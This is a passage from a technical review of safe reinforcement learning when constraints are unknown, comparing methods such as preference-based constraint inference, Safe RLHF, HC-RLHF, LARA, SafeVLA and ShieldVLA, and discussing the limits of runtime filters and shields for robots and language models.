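Demonstrations can be difficult to collect. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that constraint inference may need many of them, and proposes active learning, where the learner helps choose which data to collect next. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) handle the remaining uncertainty with an agent that weighs caution against the higher reward of paths that may include unsafe steps.

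### Labels and comparisons

People can often recognise unsafe behaviour that they couldn't define or demonstrate. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a logical rule that has blanks in it, such as "the speed must never exceed $u$". They also need 10 recordings of safe behaviour and 10 of unsafe behaviour. Their method then repeats four steps:

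1. A search program fills in the blanks so that the rule misclassifies as few recordings as possible.
2. A Lagrangian method trains a policy under this rule.
3. An expert labels 50 runs of the new policy as safe or unsafe.
4. If enough of the runs are safe (75 or 90 percent, depending on the task), the process ends. Otherwise the new labels join the old ones.

The table shows the average number of labels from these rounds and the average number of violations per episode at the end of training.

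| Task | Unknown part of the rule | Labels | No constraint | Learned rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Two boundaries | 450 | 390 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Goal | Positions of eight danger zones | 850 | 49 | 24 | 4.9 |
| Cheetah | Speed limit | 300 | 958 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The learned rules were close to the true ones but sometimes too lenient. The learned speed limit was 3.35 instead of 3.21. In the circle task, the method placed the boundaries at −0.93 and 1.06 instead of −1.20 and 1.00, so the rule was too strict on the left and too lenient on the right. In the goal task, which had 16 unknown coordinates, the method still led to five times as many violations as training with the true rule.

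A program that knew the true rule produced the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people make labeling mistakes. Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that the method can't guarantee a safe policy. While learning, the agent also has to run policies based on rules that are still wrong. Someone has to choose the template, which limits the constraints the agent can learn. If the template covers only speed, the agent can't learn to avoid a stairwell.

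Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, don't need a template. People compare two recorded episodes and say which is safer, and they also label each one as safe or unsafe. The standard model for such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each episode $\tau$ a cost score $\hat C(\tau)$ and assumes that people prefer the first with probability

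$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C(\tau_1)-\hat C(\tau_2)}}$$

The labels fix the safety limit at a score of 0, but a model can rank and classify every episode correctly and still give a policy an average score on the wrong side of that limit. Suppose the true cost limit is 10, nine episodes cost 5 each, and the tenth costs 100. The average cost is 14.5, so the policy is over the limit. If the model scores each safe episode −1 and the unsafe one 1, the average score is −0.8, and the policy appears to satisfy the constraint.

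Li and colleagues argue that this error is common because costs in safe reinforcement learning often have a long upper tail: a robot that has just hit one obstacle is likely to be near others. They propose a "dead zone", in which training pushes the scores of unsafe episodes above a positive number $\delta$, not just above 0. In the example, a score of 10 for the bad episode would raise the average to 0.1 and reveal the violation.

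The next table gives true average costs on three navigation tasks, with returns in brackets. RLSF is an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost from human feedback.

| Task (cost limit) | True costs known | With dead zone | Standard model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push (35) | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
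| Button (40) | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

With the standard model, the agent took too much risk, and with RLSF it was so cautious that it achieved little. With the dead zone, its results were close to those of an agent that knew the true costs, but it needed new labels during training. When it learned only from judgements collected beforehand, its cost on the goal task rose to 22.7, over the limit. A dead zone that was too large also made the agent overcautious, so the designer has to tune its size.

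The method assumes that people's answers contain no errors or contradictions, which is optimistic for long recordings. The agent also learns by comparing recorded episodes, so it can learn to avoid a harm only if that harm occurred in at least one of them, either on a real robot or in a simulator.

### A hazard without warning

All of these methods need some sign of the hazard before the agent meets it, but a hazard can be so sudden that there is none. Suppose someone spills oil in the robot's corridor, 1 m from the base, and grip drops from 0.55 to 0.05 within 5 cm. From its two measurements, the robot has calculated a lower bound of 0.48 on the grip at that spot, well above the threshold, so it drives into the oil. The calculation is correct, but it relies on the designer's assumption that grip varies smoothly, which no longer holds.

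The designer could allow for sudden changes, such as a drop of 0.5 within 5 cm, which is a rate of 10 per metre. But if the robot uses this rate in SNO-MDP's first step, it can certify only 2.4 cm of floor in each direction from the lower bound of 0.54 at the base, so it can hardly move. Wachi and Sui state more generally that an agent can't infer which decisions are safe if the safety function has no regularity.

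Demonstrations don't help either if the courier retired before the oil spill, and labels don't help because no recording shows a robot in oil. Nothing the robot has observed then distinguishes safe floor from dangerous floor, just as nothing distinguished the two identical doors.

Whether a hazard is sudden depends partly on what the robot measures. Measuring grip gives no warning of a stairwell, because the floor can be dry right up to the edge. If a sensor measures the distance to the nearest edge, the same stairwell becomes a gradual hazard, because the reading falls from 3 m to 1 m as the robot approaches. But someone has to think of falls before installing that sensor and choosing a threshold for it.

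The agent and every other robot in its fleet can learn from the first accident, but that doesn't help anyone the accident injures.

### Stopping or asking for help

The best reply to this argument is that an agent can avoid a hazard it doesn't recognise if it notices that the situation is unfamiliar and then stops or calls a person. A Gaussian process already measures unfamiliarity. After the robot's first measurement, the uncertainty about grip 4 m away is almost as large as before, so the robot has good reason to wait.

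An agent that stops whenever it meets something unfamiliar gives up reward. Wachi and Sui remark that the safest policy is often extremely conservative, such as staying in the same place, but that an agent exists to earn reward. Suppose the delivery robot meets something unfamiliar on one trip in five, usually a new poster or a parked trolley, and only one in a hundred of these things is dangerous. If it abandons every such trip, it loses a fifth of its deliveries. If it calls an operator instead and each call takes three minutes, then 1,000 trips require 200 calls and ten hours of work to prevent two accidents. That work is well worth doing if the accidents are falls down a stairwell onto people, but far too much if they are scratches.

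The number of calls should fall as the operator explains what is harmless, unless the warehouse keeps changing. Raising the threshold for unfamiliarity also reduces calls, but it lets more hazards through.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot that halts in a forklift lane may be worse off than one that keeps going, and an agent that controls insulin can't stop at all, since giving no insulin is also a dosing decision.

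The agent also has to notice that something is unfamiliar. The oil was 1 m from the base, between two places where the robot had measured good grip, so the Gaussian process assigned low uncertainty to that spot. A system that compares camera images of the floor with earlier ones might detect the change without identifying it as oil. The robot could then stop and send the image to an operator, who would still have to recognise the danger. If the oil is clear and the operator sees only a clean, shiny floor, they will let the robot drive on.

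## Do the same limits apply to language models and robots built on them?

To constrain a language model, developers first have to learn the cost function from human judgements, because no sensor can count a chatbot's harmful answers the way a wheel sensor counts a delivery robot's slips. They can then use the learned function in a CMDP constraint and apply a Lagrangian update, much as they would for a robot.

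### Learning a cost function for text

Developers usually turn a text-predicting model into an assistant by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score covers both usefulness and safety, so a labeller comparing a detailed answer to a dangerous question with a polite refusal has to decide which matters more.

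Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split this judgement in two. Labellers first marked each response as safe or unsafe. It counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm that the researchers had fixed beforehand. The labellers then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model $C$, which minimises

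$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful of two responses, $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term is the Bradley–Terry comparison. The other two put the boundary between safe and unsafe at a score of 0. For example, an unsafe response adds 1.31 to the loss if it scores $-1$ but only 0.13 if it scores $+2$.

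Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to achieve with reinforcement learning and constrained the average instead:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

where a larger $d$ makes the constraint stricter. Like any limit on average cost, this one lets many harmless answers offset a very harmful one. Ramirez and colleagues warn that under a fixed penalty, a language model that should never answer unsafely may do so occasionally for a modest gain in helpfulness. A constraint on the average permits the same trade, up to its limit.

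The researchers ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with new labels and new reward and cost models in each round. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the data. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human judges found the final model more helpful. In a separate comparison, none of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the Lagrangian method.

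### What "known" means for a language model

The known part of this constraint consists of 14 categories, a set of instructions to labellers and the labels they produced. Suppose none of the categories covers a chatbot that encourages lonely users to depend on it. Labellers who follow the instructions will mark such responses as safe, and the cost model will learn to give them negative scores. A robot's cost function leaves out an unlisted hazard, whereas this cost model can score one as safe. The model may also detect some unlisted harms because they resemble listed ones, but a developer can't rely on that.

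The labels are also noisy. Labellers agreed with one another on safety in 66.53 percent of cases, which is better than the 61.65 percent for a single overall preference but far less reliable than a wheel sensor. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds ranked 70 percent of test pairs correctly and correctly classified 86 percent of responses as safe or unsafe.

Others have kept using these judgements for years. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also trains a language model under a cost limit, takes its harm signal from the cost model that Dai and colleagues' group released, so any improvement in the optimisation method leaves the list of harms unchanged.

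### Stronger guarantees about the same cost model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that the trained model must pass before anyone uses it. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts, trains a candidate under a deliberately strict version of the constraint, and then computes an upper bound on the candidate's average cost from the unused prompts:

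$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\bar C$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost over $m$ responses, and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the method returns no model. Suppose the limit is 0, the mean cost is $-0.2$, the standard deviation is 5 and $\delta$ is 0.1. With 1,000 prompts, $U$ is just above 0 and the candidate fails, but with 4,000, $U$ is $-0.1$ and the same candidate passes.

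Under the theorem, the method returns a model that exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$. This never happened in 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 percent. In a single trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF stayed within all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

This guarantee limits expected cost with high confidence, but the learned cost model measures that cost. If the model scores a harmful answer as safe, the test does too. The proof also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts after deployment as in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common or be worded differently, which would weaken the guarantee.

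*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the problem of the robot that kept switching routes. It proposes a training update intended to make the last version of a language model converge, because developers deploy that version.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method that lets developers change the cost limit without retraining the language model. In its simplest form, the model writes several responses and a program picks the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$, the reward minus the weighted cost. Raising $\lambda$ never raises the average cost, so a binary search on a small set of prompts finds the weight that just meets the limit. For one model with three billion parameters, that weight was 0.6.

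LARA gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing $\lambda$ made little difference. The researchers argue that this judge's scores mix the two qualities, since its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models they preferred. This is plausible, but those models were trained on the same style of labels as LARA's cost model, so they are not a fully independent check. LARA makes the limit easy to change, but a new category of harm still needs labels and a new cost model.

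### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "find a bed" and produces robot movements. Most of these models learn by imitating demonstrations. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that imitation doesn't enforce safety when the robot is in use, and *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) adds that the resulting policy doesn't represent the consequences of its actions.

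Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, fine-tuned one of these models with a Lagrangian method in simulated homes. Here programs can detect harm, because the simulator knows where everything is. The cost function covers five kinds of event:

- getting stuck or colliding in tight corners
- hitting an object that the robot saw earlier but no longer sees
- damaging fragile items near the target
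- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on a table edge
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

The limit was set at 20 percent of the cost that an ordinary fine-tuned robot incurred. This is a practical choice, but it makes the limit depend on how unsafely the ordinary robot behaved, not on how much damage a household would accept.

The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the same kind of model for task success alone. The first two rows are navigation tests. In the third, the researchers gave the robots tasks they could hardly ever complete.

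| Test | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: average cost | FLaRe: success | FLaRe: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes like those in training | 86.5% | 1.9 | 82.2% | 12.4 |
| 81 unfamiliar types of scene | 39% | 1.0 | 37% | 10.5 |
| Nearly impossible tasks | about 0% | 2.2 | about 0% | 71.7 |

The constrained robot became much less capable in unfamiliar scenes but still behaved safely. Smaller changes affected safety more. For navigation in the original homes, the cost limit works out at about 2.3. New colours, lighting or materials each pushed the average cost over that limit, to between 2.5 and 3.2, though the robot remained far safer than FLaRe.

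Zhang and colleagues also came close to measuring a second cost function that the agent never receives, which other studies of changing conditions do not do. They asked GPT-4 to describe unsafe behaviour in recorded runs and derived five new rules from its answers, such as not hitting walls and not getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA's total cost under these rules was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. They present this as evidence that the robot learned a general safety logic, but their own check shows that the original cost function already caught between 95 and 100 percent of the violations of each new rule. The robot had therefore already trained to avoid nearly all of these events. Counting only the violations that the original function missed would show more about unlisted hazards.

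Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the simulator's programs with written questions. A separate vision-language model scores each camera frame on, for instance, how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. The method uses a weighted sum of these scores, calibrated with one safe-or-unsafe label per episode, to train a critic that estimates whether the robot can still avoid harm. Where the critic estimates that it can, the policy learns only from reward, and elsewhere it learns only to get back to safety.

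On a cluttered navigation task, average cost fell from SafeVLA's 14.6 to 6.9, and success rose from 34 to 54 percent. On a tabletop task, average cost fell from 13.4 to 3.5, and success rose from 34 to 45 percent. Replacing the questions with a plain collision signal lowered average cost further, to 2.8 and 1.2 respectively, but success dropped to 31 and 25 percent. Despite the method's name, no shield runs after training. Tayal and Nambi measured safety but do not guarantee it, because the critic can be wrong.

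Adding a question is easier than programming a new detector, but it requires retraining the critic and the robot's policy. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves such training into a learned video model that predicts the results of actions, so the robot can make its mistakes in imagined scenes. A hazard the video model can't predict will be missing from those scenes too.

Filters avoid retraining the robot. *VLSA* (2025) objects that SafeVLA needs expensive retraining and treats safety as a soft goal. It proposes a constraint layer that works with existing models, and reports 59 percent better obstacle avoidance and 17 percent more task success. *SafeLoop* (2026) wraps a robot model in a monitor that can roll back risky movements. With one model, the share of attempts with hazards to the robot's body fell from 22.9 to 5.7 percent. These are large improvements, but a 5.7 percent hazard rate is far from a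 hard guarantee. *VLA-Stem* (2026) also cautions that filters can become less reliable in complex or changing surroundings.

### Written rules at run time

Developers can also add a filter to a chatbot. A second model, called a classifier, reads each request or answer and decides whether to block it. Dai and colleagues recommended such checks alongside their training method. In *Safe RLHF-V*, a version of Safe RLHF for models that also take images, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested a guard model that rejects unsafe answers and has the main model try again. Five rounds of this improved safety by 40.9 percent on average, while constrained training improved it by 34.2 percent. The figures come from different tests, so they don't show which approach is better.

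Some classifiers learn from labelled examples, as a cost model does, and others start from a written policy. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) learn from examples that a language model generates from written rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models (2025) take the policy as input along with the text they classify, so an edit to the policy applies from the next request, much as editing a specification changes what a robot's shield blocks.

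| Approach | What a new kind of misuse requires | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF | New labels, a new cost model, retraining of the language model | After all three steps |
| LARA | New labels, a new cost model, a new weight | Once the cost model is ready |
| SafeVLA | A new detector in the simulator, retraining of the robot model | After retraining |
| ShieldVLA | A new written question, retraining of the critic and the robot model | After retraining |
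| Classifier trained on examples from written rules | A new rule, new examples, retraining of the classifier | After the classifier's retraining |
| Classifier that reads the policy | A new rule | At the next request |

The last row gives the time needed to change the rule after somebody has noticed and described the misuse. The classifier might still misapply the new rule, and the developer needs examples to measure how often. A classical shield doesn't have this problem, because it is a program that applies its rule exactly.

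Small error rates matter when misuse is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier misses 5 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 950 harmful ones and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so more than 90 percent of its blocks are mistakes. A developer who edits a rule to catch the remaining 50 could easily add thousands of mistaken blocks.

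*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that no finite set of handcrafted rules can cover every situation a robot meets. It describes attempts to train a general sense of safety instead, such as Google's Gemini Robotics models, which learn from written principles. This may help with hazards that nobody listed, but it makes the constraint harder to check, because no explicit rule defines which actions the robot will avoid.

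### Why shields are scarce for text

A language model generates its answer in small pieces called tokens, so a shield could in principle check each token as it would check each of a robot's movements. The induction argument behind safety filters requires a safe action to be available at every step. This requirement is easier to meet in text than in driving, because a chatbot can nearly always stop writing or decline.

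A shield also needs a rule that a program can evaluate. A filter can enforce "never print a word from this list" without exception, but a program cannot evaluate "never cause harm", because whether an answer is harmful depends on who reads it and why. The same dosage information can help a nurse and endanger someone else. When labellers agree on safety only two-thirds of the time, no formula can match all their judgements.

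The shield's other input is a model that includes everything the environment might do. For a chatbot, the environment includes the user, who may act on an answer weeks later, where the system can't observe it. If the model allowed for every possible user, almost any useful answer could lead to harm, so the shield would block nearly everything. Even a refusal can do harm, for example when someone needs first-aid advice.

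Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues explain that applying their cost limit exactly at each token would require averaging over all possible continuations, which is not feasible. LARA's link to the expected cost is therefore exact only when it scores complete responses, and it is a heuristic when it guides the model token by token.

Stronger guarantees are possible when a language model acts through a limited set of commands. If an AI office assistant can send email only through one function, a program can require a person's approval before each call, so the assistant can't send an unapproved email. The guarantee doesn't cover what the email says, and a person could still overlook a harmful sentence and approve the email.
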